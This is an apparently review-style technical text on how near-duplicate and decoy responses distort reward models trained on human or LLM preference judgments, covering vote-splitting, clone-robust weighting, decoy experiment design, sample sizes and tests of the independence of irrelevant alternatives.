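Xu and colleagues show how near-duplicates can mislead a reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. They choose among A1 and A2, two equivalent answers of the popular kind (like "cat" and "feline"), and B, an answer of the other kind. A1 and A2 split their supporters evenly, so each gets 30% of the choices and B gets 40%.

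A reward model based on Luce's rule can match these shares only by giving B the highest reward:

$$r_B-r_{A1}=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=\ln\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29.$$

It then predicts that B would beat A1 in a pair 57% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A language model tuned towards high rewards will learn to write the less popular kind of answer.

This can also happen when the mix of answers varies from menu to menu. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the popular kind, $q$ the share of the model's responses that are of that kind, and $K$ the number of responses on each menu. In menus that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up on average a fraction

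$$F=\frac{q-q^K}{1-q^K-(1-q)^K}$$

of the responses. If the two kinds had equal rewards, Luce's rule would predict that people choose the popular kind with frequency $F$. They actually choose it with frequency $p$, so if $p$ is smaller than $F$, fitting lowers its reward below the rival's. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple reward model that gives one score to each kind.

With two responses, $F$ is always 1/2, so the kind that most people prefer gets the higher reward. If the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, $F$ is 60% for menus of three, 66% for menus of four and 76% for menus of eight. A kind that 60% of people prefer would tie with its rival in menus of three and lose in longer menus. As menus get longer, $F$ approaches $q$, so a model that already writes mostly what people like is more likely to produce misleading data.

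### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested this with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4 tended to add some background. They used two training sets of 800 menus each. Every menu had one answer from GPT-3.5, plus one answer from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second.

GPT-4 was the annotator. For each menu, the researchers asked it to choose either a concise answer (30% of the time) or an informative one (70%). It chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time in both training sets. The researchers then trained reward models on these choices and tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

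The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotator about 70% of the time, which is close to the best possible when the annotator's taste varies at random. The one trained on menus of four was less than 50% accurate, worse than guessing, and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. Vote-splitting would produce this, because three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

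This is good evidence of how a standard reward model handles split votes, but weaker evidence about real annotators. The researchers set the 30:70 mix of tastes themselves, and they report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results. As with the pets, two groups with stable tastes are enough to produce the result.

Real annotators may also split their votes less evenly than perfect vote-splitting assumes. In the example with A1, A2 and B, the reward model ranks B highest only if the two equivalent answers together take less than two-thirds of the choices. Perfect vote-splitting gives them 60%, and Luce's rule gives them 75%. The classification model Jev's response to paraphrases was about halfway between those two predictions. If judges responded to near-copies in the same way, the two answers' combined share would be close to the two-thirds threshold.

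### What rankings and pairs would have recorded

The error depends heavily on what the developer records. The table shows what a reward model would learn from the same people under five recording methods, assuming they order A1 and A2 at random.

| Data and method | Reward of A1 minus reward of B | Predicted chance that A1 beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons of pairs | +0.41 | 60% |
| First choice from all three | −0.29 | 43% |
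| First choice from all three, converted to pairs | −0.29 | 43% |
| Full ranking, converted to pairs | +0.41 | 60% |
| Full ranking, fitted with Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | 67% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer menu into pairs might give more robust results. That doesn't help in this example if the developer knows only each person's first choice. When someone picks A1, the developer can record that A1 beat B, but not that the person also prefers A2 to B. When someone picks B, the developer records a loss for both A1 and A2. Among 100 people, A1 therefore gets 30 wins and 40 losses against B, which leads to the same wrong reward as before.

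A full ranking supplies the missing comparisons. Everyone who puts A1 or A2 first puts the other second, so 60% of people rank each of them above B. Plackett–Luce also gets the order right, but it exaggerates their lead over B because it counts those second places as extra evidence of strength.

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often convert rankings into pairs, which would prevent this error. But some large datasets record only a first choice. In Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), annotators in five countries picked one response out of four.

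When a set of responses is repetitive, people also can't choose the kinds of answer it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues reduced repetition by having one model write several responses together, with instructions to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. In tests on everyday prompts, sets of four ordinary samples included a response with traditional values 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the new method.

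More varied menus may encourage a compromise effect instead. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people using menus that each included responses representing two opposite values, a balanced response between them, and a model's default answer. People's average scores clustered around "balanced". They may really prefer balanced responses, but the balanced response was always the middle option, and the survey had no menus without the extremes for comparison.

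### A model that expects near-duplicates

Another solution is to use a model of choice that doesn't assume IIA. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such model, the correlated probit. It assumes that the values people place on the responses follow a joint normal distribution, so people who like one response may also tend to like another. Near-duplicates are then responses whose values are strongly correlated.

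They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. If all responses are equally good on average, each wins half of its comparisons, however closely related some of them are. People's first choices among three responses can reveal the correlations. Three equally good and unrelated responses would each get a third of the choices, while two near-copies and an equally good rival would get about 25%, 25% and 50%. Near-copies are therefore useful data for this model, although they cause errors in a Luce-type reward model.

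The proof excludes exact copies. Like any mix of stable tastes, the model can account for the similarity effect but not the attraction effect.

### Duplicates spread across a dataset of pairs

Near-duplicates can distort a reward model even if no annotator sees them together. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study datasets in which every judgment compares two responses. They call two responses approximate clones if they are very close on some measure of distance and all annotators value them almost equally. For example, two texts might be identical except that one replaces an adjective with a synonym.

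They give an example with three responses, which could be descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art and food, and three groups of annotators. The first group (40% of the population) ranks them romance, art, food; the second (30%) ranks them food, romance, art; and the third (30%) ranks them art, food, romance. Annotators in every group occasionally make mistakes. The table shows how often each response wins, counting a comparison with itself or an exact copy as half a win.

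| Response | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average after copying food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

When annotators disagree like this, no single set of rewards can match every win rate. If the data cover all pairs equally, the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate, much like the Borda count voting rule. Romance comes first in the original dataset. Art usually beats food responses and romance usually loses to them, so adding a second food response moves art into first place.

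This differs from the similarity effect because nobody's choice between any two responses has changed. If the same annotators saw all four responses at once and picked their favourites without mistakes, the two food responses would get 15% each, while romance would keep 40% and art 30%. Food would look less popular, but romance would stay ahead of art, whereas duplicates across the pairs change the order of romance and art even though neither has a copy.

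The two effects also have different causes. Vote-splitting affects first choices from a menu even when one set of rewards fits all the pairs, as with A1, A2 and B. Extra pairs matter only when no single set of rewards fits, apart from small changes caused by the usual penalty on very large rewards. No single set fits in the Paris example, because most people prefer romance to art, art to food, and food to romance. Converting full rankings into pairs would remove the vote-splitting there, but the extra food response would still put art first.

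### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust if, for any tolerance, however small, there is some distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance. The rewards of the two near-duplicates must also differ by no more than the tolerance. The researchers prove that the standard method fails this test.

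Their solution gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two weights, so the fitted rewards minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\,\ln\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

plus a weighted penalty on large rewards. Here, $p(x\succ y)$ is the share of comparisons that $x$ wins against $y$.

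For example, suppose every possible response is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has responses at three of its corners. The middle one has a weight of 0.25 and the outer two have 0.375 each. Adding a near-duplicate 0.1 away from one of the outer responses gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If the two food responses likewise shared the weight of one, the average win rates would return to their original values and romance would stay first.

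The proof that this method is robust relies on three assumptions:

- A small change in a response's position changes each annotator's reward for it by only a small amount.
- The dataset includes a comparison of every pair of responses.
- The win rates in the data match those in the population.

The first assumption is the most doubtful for factual answers. Two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in the date may have very similar embeddings, but readers who know the date will value them very differently. A response with one wrong date is also likely to work well as an attraction decoy, so the weighting could treat a decoy as a harmless duplicate.

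Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. Developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they have to decide how close two responses must be to count as similar. Procaccia and colleagues tested their method with an embedding model that, in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, gave high similarity scores to many pairs with different ideas.

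In that test, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three groups of annotators with the preferences described above. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The first used descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and the second added restaurants as a fourth topic, so about half of its descriptions were about eating. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed between datasets and romance stayed first.

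The test used newly written responses, so most appeared in only one comparison. The weighting therefore worked even though the data didn't meet the second assumption. However, the researchers chose both the topics and the circular preferences, and they say the result doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might cover all three topics.

Dropping the reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called a maximal lottery, which picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of responses beats it on average. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can, no matter how small the difference.

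Xu and colleagues describe a related failure in inclusive learning, a training method that aims to make a language model's answers reflect the range of people's preferences. The method uses the probability that the model writes a response as that response's strength. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer a longer one that has 100. If all wordings of an idea are equally probable, training on pairwise comparisons makes each wording of the short idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the long one. But the long idea has ten times as many wordings, so the model expresses the short one only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Longer ideas usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, even when annotators only compare pairs and most of them prefer the short one.

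## What designs can detect these effects in preference data?

Testing for these effects requires judgments of the same two responses in different sets of options, with nothing else changed. A good experiment divides judges into three groups. One group sees only the two responses, another also sees a third response (a decoy) expected to help the first, and the last sees the two with a decoy expected to help the second. The experiment fails if judges already strongly prefer one of the two responses or don't see the decoy as the experimenter does, so most of the work comes before anyone judges a set of three.

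### Finding two responses that judges like about equally

The two main responses have neutral labels, X and Y, because each is the target in one menu and the competitor in another. A decoy can hardly help a response that nearly everyone already prefers, so the experimenter runs a pilot with many prompts and keeps those where, say, 40% to 60% of judges prefer X.

The main experiment then has to measure the pair again, because some pairs that split evenly among 20 pilot judges have a true split of 65:35 and will move back towards it. An analyst who compared the pilot figure with the results from the menu of three would mistake that shift for an effect of the decoy. Rajput and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their two main categories for each text in a separate run, whose results they never used as measurements.

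Judges may split evenly between two responses because they are undecided, or because half strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y. In the second case, a decoy will change hardly anyone's choice. An LLM judge that always picks the first response also produces a 50% split once the experimenter averages over both orders. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by looking at each order separately and asking human judges how strong their preference is.

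Instructions can't guarantee an even split either. Valkanova and Yordanov designed their two main candidates to be equally good, but a few pairs split unevenly. One possible cause, which they did not control for, is the order in which each description listed the qualifications.

### Writing and checking the added responses

The Moon landing answers are an example of what the experimenter has to write. X is the 14-word answer with six correct details, and Y is "In July 1969."

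| Effect | Addition that should help X | Addition that should help Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | The 25-word answer with the same six details | "In the month of July 1969." |
| Compromise | The 27-word answer with ten details | "1969." |
| Similarity | "During July 1969." | A rewording of X with the same details and length |

Raters who are not judges in the main experiment then compare each addition with X and with Y, two responses at a time. The raters are separate because the check would draw the judges' attention to the decoy's faults. For an attraction decoy aimed at X, nearly all raters should prefer X to the decoy, but a fair number should prefer the decoy to Y. If nearly all of them also prefer Y to the decoy, both responses dominate it, as with the mouldy orange.

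A compromise decoy should win a reasonable share of comparisons against both X and Y. A similarity decoy should split evenly with the response it copies and do about as well as that response against the other response. If the main judge is a language model, the relevant check is its own pairwise choices, made in separate calls.

Decoys need checking even when they are numerical. Hasan and colleagues found that they had miscopied one walking shoe's comfort rating as 26 instead of 58. The intended target still dominated that shoe and the target's rival still didn't, so they kept the data but left shoes out of their comparison of old and new products. A similar error would be harder to find in a paragraph of prose.

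### Menus and display orders

The experimenter assigns judges to the three menus at random. The two larger menus have the same number of responses, so a difference between them can't come from the length of the list. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, consider this the main advantage of designs with two menus of three. A direct test of regularity still requires the pair. A fourth menu, with an added response that both X and Y dominate, would show the effect of a longer list when the decoy favours neither.

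The pair has two display orders and each of the two menus of three has six, which makes 14 displays, each used equally often within its menu. Using only one order can give misleading results. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of choices between rectangles in which three of the six orders produced strong attraction, two produced strong repulsion and one produced little or no effect. With LLM judges, the labels A, B and C should also rotate separately from the positions, because models can favour a letter as well as a place in the list.

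People may remember and repeat their earlier choices, so a person should see a given prompt in only one menu. Hasan and colleagues showed each product twice and had people name state capitals between the two halves of the experiment. An LLM judge has no memory of earlier calls unless the experimenter supplies it, so the same judge can assess every menu.

### Three measures

Suppose judges rank every response they see and produce these invented results:

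| Menu | X first | Y first | Decoy first | X above Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |
| X, Y and X's decoy | 56% | 41% | 3% | 58% |
| X, Y and Y's decoy | 41% | 56% | 3% | 42% |

The raw target share is the target's share of all first choices. Here it rises from 50% to 56% when either decoy is added, which violates regularity. The relative target share leaves out judges who rank the decoy first. Here it is 56/97, or 58%, and any change from its value for the pair alone violates IIA. The third measure is the share of judges who rank the target above the competitor, wherever they rank the decoy. It also rises to 58%, so the order of X and Y depends on the menu.

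The third measure uses every judgment, whereas the relative share drops the judges who chose the decoy, which was the problem with Sen's restaurant experiment. Unlike the relative share, the third measure also can't shift just because judges have different stable tastes.

The raw share is the least sensitive of the three measures. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, reports that all three effects robustly changed the relative share, but attraction and compromise had only weak effects on the raw share. Finding no rise in the raw share therefore doesn't show that the added response had no effect.

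Decoy choices also complicate claims of repulsion, because a target can lose share only to the decoy. Frederick and colleagues therefore counted decoy choices against whichever effect they were testing. When the target's share fell, they added the decoy's share to the target's before testing the difference, and when the target's share rose, they added the decoy's share to the competitor's. In one study, grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% to 39% after diluted grape was added and took 6%. They treated this as a fall from 53% to 45%, which tests whether the competitor gained share.

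### When judges often choose the decoy

Judges rarely choose a dominated response but may often choose an extreme one. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people chose the decoy in 2% of attraction trials and 27% of compromise trials. The researchers designed the compromise decoys, which were extreme gambles, to be about as appealing as the main gambles.

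This can bias the relative share when researchers pool the choices from both menus. In a numerical example from Katsimpokis and colleagues, X beats Y by 60 to 40 whatever else is on the menu, so IIA holds, and judges make 50 choices from each menu. Nobody chooses X's decoy, but Y's decoy gets half the choices from its menu.

| Menu | Target choices | Competitor choices | Decoy choices | Relative target share |
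|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X's decoy | 30 | 20 | 0 | 60% |
| With Y's decoy | 10 | 15 | 25 | 40% |

The average of the two shares is 50%, which is correct because neither decoy changed the odds. Pooling the choices gives 40/75, or 53%, which falsely indicates an effect. The menu with X's decoy supplied twice as many of the pooled choices as the other menu, so pooling gave more weight to the menu where the target was X, the more popular response. If X's decoy had been the popular one, pooling would have given 47%, falsely indicating a reversed effect.

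Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan, in *Unmasking the Flaws of Triplet-Triplet Attraction Effect Measures*, prove that when IIA holds, the pooled figure is 50% only if X and Y are equally popular or the two decoys take equal shares. Starting with an evenly split pair therefore protects against the bias, but averaging the target's shares from the two triplets removes it entirely.

The difference between the pooled measure and the average has affected published conclusions. Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five studies of all three effects, with 15 tests in total. The two methods gave different results in four tests, all involving compromise or similarity. In three of these, an effect appeared only with the pooled measure, and in the fourth, only with the average.

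Averaging can also hide a failure of IIA. Suppose X's decoy raises X from 50% to 60%, but Y's decoy lowers Y from 50% to 40%. The average target share is still 50%. Rath and colleagues treat this as a missed effect and recommend comparing each larger menu with the pair. IIA has indeed failed, but X gained from both additions, so the cause may be the longer list rather than dominance, and the average correctly leaves the change out of the attraction effect. It is safest to report all three menus separately and then the average.

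### How many judgments are enough?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. To compare a share $p_1$ in one menu with $p_2$ in another, each menu needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

judgments. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

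If 50% of judgments rank X above Y in the pair and 58% do so when X's decoy is added, detecting the difference takes about 605 judgments per menu, or roughly 1,210 in total. If the experimenter instead compares a menu containing X's decoy with one containing Y's decoy, and X ranks above Y in 58% of judgments in the first and 42% in the second, the difference is twice as large. About 150 judgments per menu are then enough, or roughly 300 in total. A direct test of regularity still needs the larger numbers.

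The smaller sample is enough only if the two decoys have equally large effects. If Y's decoy has no effect, the comparison is between 58% and 50%, and an experiment with 150 judgments per menu would detect that difference only about 29% of the time. When the outcome is the relative share, these sample sizes count only judgments that choose X or Y. If 27% of judges choose the decoy, collecting 150 usable choices takes about 205 judgments.

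Hasan and colleagues planned for 900 judgments to detect a relative share of 58%. Their test of a single share against 50% would need only about 300 by the standards above, but they wanted 95% power and used a much stricter threshold because they ran 24 such tests. Earlier results ranged from 50.4% to 82%, so planning for the larger effects would be risky. Halving the expected shift from eight points to four raises the requirement from 605 judgments per menu to about 2,450.

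The formula also assumes independent judgments, which is rarely true when many judges see the same prompts. A decoy may work well for a question about the Moon and do nothing for a request to write a poem. Suppose its effect averages eight points but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if every prompt appears in both menus, so that differences in the popularity of X and Y cancel out, fewer than 28 prompts would not give 80% power with any number of judges. With 100 prompts, the experimenter would need about 840 judgments per menu instead of 605.

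If different prompts appear in different menus, their differences in popularity also add to the uncertainty. The usual correction multiplies the required number by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments of the same prompt. With ten judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 605 to about 1,700. In both cases, new prompts reduce the uncertainty more than extra judgments of old ones.

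### Repeat calls and noise in LLM judges

Extra judgments are easy to collect from an LLM judge, but repeating the same case doesn't provide evidence about new ones. Valkanova and Yordanov collected 600 answers from GPT-4 for each job and menu. That is enough to measure a large shift precisely for the nurse job, but any generalisation to other jobs rests on a sample of only six jobs.

Repeat calls are useful for measuring how much a judge's answers vary when nothing has changed. Rajput and colleagues based their main measure on this variation. For each menu, they calculated the log odds between the two main options, averaged over matched display orders. They first added 0.005 to each probability because the model sometimes returned exact zeros. They ran every menu twice.

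Let $\Delta$ be the measured change in the log-odds when the third option is present. Its square is too large on average, because noise makes even identical menus differ and squaring removes the sign. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs of the larger and smaller menus, the corrected value is

$$y=\Delta^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}.$$

This works because each measurement is the true value plus independent noise. On average, $\Delta^2$ equals the square of the true shift plus the noise variance of both menus. The difference between two runs of one menu contains two independent draws of that menu's noise, so half its square averages to that menu's noise variance. Subtracting this half-square for each menu leaves, on average, the square of the true shift.

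For example, suppose the log-odds are 0.10 in the pair and 0.40 with the decoy, so $\Delta^2$ is 0.09. If the two runs of the larger menu differ by 0.20 and those of the pair by 0.10, the correction is 0.025 and $y$ is 0.065. For a single prompt, $y$ is unreliable and can be negative, so the analyst averages it over many prompts before taking the square root. In simulated data with no true shift, the corrected measure averaged zero, while subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the shift gave a positive result.

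The squared measure detects shifts in any direction, including those that cancel out across prompts, but it can't distinguish attraction from repulsion. Distinguishing them requires the signed average of $\Delta$, in which noise tends to cancel without a correction.

### Showing that an effect is absent or small

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. To show that a decoy has no important effect, the researcher must decide in advance how large a shift would matter and then rule out a shift that large. An equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The 90% confidence interval for the shift must lie entirely within the chosen margin.

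Rajput and colleagues used such a test to check whether unrelated questions in the same call affected an answer. They required the average change in probability to be within two percentage points. They also required the typical change for individual texts to be below one point, because an average near zero could hide large shifts in opposite directions. One kind of added option had no detectable average effect, but they said explicitly that this was not evidence of equivalence.

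Ruling out an effect often takes more data than finding one. If the true shift between the pair and the menu of three is zero, a researcher needs about 2,700 judgments per menu for an 80% chance of ruling out a shift larger than four points. Katsimpokis and colleagues prefer Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of no effect and some effect. Bayes factors can also support a null result, but they depend on which effect sizes the researcher considers plausible beforehand.

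### Deciding the rules in advance

Preregistration, or recording the plan in advance, is especially useful here because researchers could defend several measures and exclusion rules. With written responses, a researcher could also relabel the decoy after seeing the results, by deciding that judges cared about tone instead of length. The plan should name the target in each menu, the expected direction, the main measure and the rule for excluding careless judges. Hasan and colleagues planned to exclude people who chose the decoy in more than three of their 12 choices, and to report results with and without them.

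For a commercial model, the plan also has to account for changes in the model. Rajput and colleagues fixed the model version, froze their materials and analysis code, and mixed the calls for all experiments in random order. Their account ran out of credit after 210,505 calls, which stopped the run for six hours. Because the calls were mixed, the pause affected every condition equally. A repeat of the basic menus at the end found no drift. The four main experiments cost $6.79, so a similar test with short texts is affordable, although full responses would use more input.

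### What existing datasets can show

Developers already hold many comparisons and rankings, and reanalysing these would be cheaper than running a new experiment. Whether this is possible depends mainly on which menus the dataset contains.

| Data | What an analyst can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Whether one strength per response fits all the pairs | Whether a third response changes a comparison |
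| One menu per prompt, ranked | Whether Plackett–Luce fits the rankings of that menu | Whether another menu would change the order |
| Overlapping menus, assigned by some other process | Whether the odds or order differ between menus | Whether the menu caused the difference |
| Overlapping menus, assigned at random | IIA and menu-independent order, plus regularity if one menu contains the other | Which attributes caused the shift |

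Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of four responses as a choice from four, then three, then two. The later stages can't replace a menu that never included the winner, because the winner was still on the screen when the judge picked the second-best response.

Splitting rankings into pairs discards the record of which other responses each judge saw. Suppose 100 judges see X and Y alone, 100 see them with X's decoy and 100 see them with Y's decoy, and the numbers who rank X above Y are 50, 58 and 42. After the split, the file has 300 comparisons of X with Y, and X won 150. A Bradley–Terry model fits that 50% perfectly, but nobody can recover the shifts from the file. To avoid this, developers only need to store with every pair an identifier for the menu, the full list of responses and their order.

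Some recent datasets nearly have the right structure. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, built menus of 5, 10 and 20 responses from four collections, including Chatbot Arena and the summarisation dataset TL;DR. Nine judge models assessed roughly 3,000 menus of each size from each collection, and the researchers stored the full probabilities. If any of the smaller menus are contained in larger ones, an analyst could compare the odds of the same two responses across menu sizes.

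Li and colleagues found that a judge's confidence in its top choice became a worse guide to human agreement as menus grew. On TL;DR, higher confidence went with lower agreement 14% of the time for a Qwen model choosing among 5 responses, and 34% of the time when it chose among 20. They attribute this to the judge dividing its probability among more responses. A judge that follows Luce's rule exactly also does that, so falling confidence is not evidence of a context effect.

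### When the menu depends on the judge

Comparing choices across overlapping menus can mislead if different kinds of people or prompts get different menus. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the menu doesn't change either group's percentage.

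Now suppose that three-quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three-quarters of the dog people see a cat, a dog and a fish. Cat people then make up half of those who see the pair but only a tenth of those who see all three animals. The dog's share is 50% in the pair and 70% with all three. This looks like a violation of regularity, although the fish didn't affect anyone's choice. If the whole population saw each menu, the dog's share would be 62.5% in both.

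If people have stable tastes and the same mix of people sees both menus, adding an option can't raise another option's share. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when menus depend on the person, people who each follow Luce's rule can produce any pattern of choices. Preference data could have the same problem if, say, a developer collects extra responses only for difficult prompts. Judgments from the longer menus would then differ because the prompts are harder.

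The best solution is to assign menus at random. If that isn't possible, an analyst who knows how the menus came about can give more weight to people who saw a menu that their group rarely gets. In the pet example, each cat person who saw the fish would count as four people and each dog person who saw it would count as one and a third, which brings the dog's share back to 62.5%. The analyst can also include facts about the person in the choice model. These two adjustments work only if the known facts capture whatever links people's tastes to their menus.

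Differences between people can look like context effects when different people choose from different menus. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, analysed more than 8,000 choices from surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops, and rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. But the forms of transport available to people depend on where and how they live. When Tomlinson and colleagues added information about the travellers, allowing for context effects no longer improved the fit significantly. In a dataset of hotel bookings, however, context effects remained significant after similar adjustments.

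### Models that estimate context effects

The test that Seshadri and colleagues applied to the travel surveys uses a model in which every option on the menu can raise or lower the value of every other. If $u_{xz}$ is the effect of option $z$ on option $x$, then

$$P(x\mid M)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z\in M,\,z\neq x}u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y\in M}\exp\left(\sum_{z\in M,\,z\neq y}u_{yz}\right)}.$$

In this model, adding a decoy D to X and Y changes the log-odds of X against Y by $u_{XD}-u_{YD}$. Luce's rule is a special case of the model, so an analyst can fit both and test whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected Luce's rule in about 5% of cases, which is the intended rate. A test that used separate probabilities for every menu rejected it far too often unless the dataset was large.

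Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of a single size can't determine the values of $u$, no matter how many choices the analyst has. A dataset in which everyone picks one response out of four therefore can't identify the model. Such data can still show that IIA has failed if the menus overlap, because under IIA the odds of choosing X over Y should be the same whichever other two responses are in the menu. Estimating how strongly each response affects the others requires a second menu size.

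The model also needs the same options to appear repeatedly, so it suits choices between buses and trains better than choices between chatbot responses written for a single prompt. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) offers an alternative that describes every option by the same features and lets the weight of each feature depend on the menu's average features. For example, brevity might count for more when the average response is long. With two features, such as length and number of correct details, this model has only six parameters, which an analyst can estimate from thousands of different prompts.

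The model's simplicity makes it hard to detect attraction and similarity together. A slightly worse version of Y and an equally good copy of Y have almost the same features, so adding either one changes the menu's averages in almost the same way. The model must therefore predict nearly the same shift in the odds between X and Y for both, whereas attraction would favour Y and similarity would favour X. To separate the two effects, an analyst would have to add a variable that records whether one response dominates another, which again requires raters when the responses are prose.

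### The limits of testing IIA

Testing IIA in general is much harder than testing for one kind of decoy, because a judge who satisfies IIA must have a fixed strength for each response, while a judge who violates it can do so differently in every menu. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) studies how many choices any test needs to catch every violation above a given size.

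Their lower bound depends on $d$, the sum of the sizes of all the menus under study. For $n$ responses and every possible menu, $d$ is about $n2^{n-1}$, and the required number of choices grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest violation that the test must detect. Going from 10 responses to 20 raises this bound about 23-fold. If the test covers only pairs, the bound merely doubles, but such a test can only find patterns such as cycles.

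These are lower bounds for the worst case, so they don't guarantee that a test of the stated size exists. Most of the older tests in common use estimate the strengths with and without one option and check whether the estimates differ. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which such tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

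A decoy experiment avoids the exponential growth because it tests one predicted direction on a few menus. Detecting a small shift still takes many judgments. Luce roughly estimated that a convincing test comparing the odds of two options in a pair and in a menu of three would need thousands of choices. Detecting a four-point shift requires a similar number, 2,450 judgments per menu.
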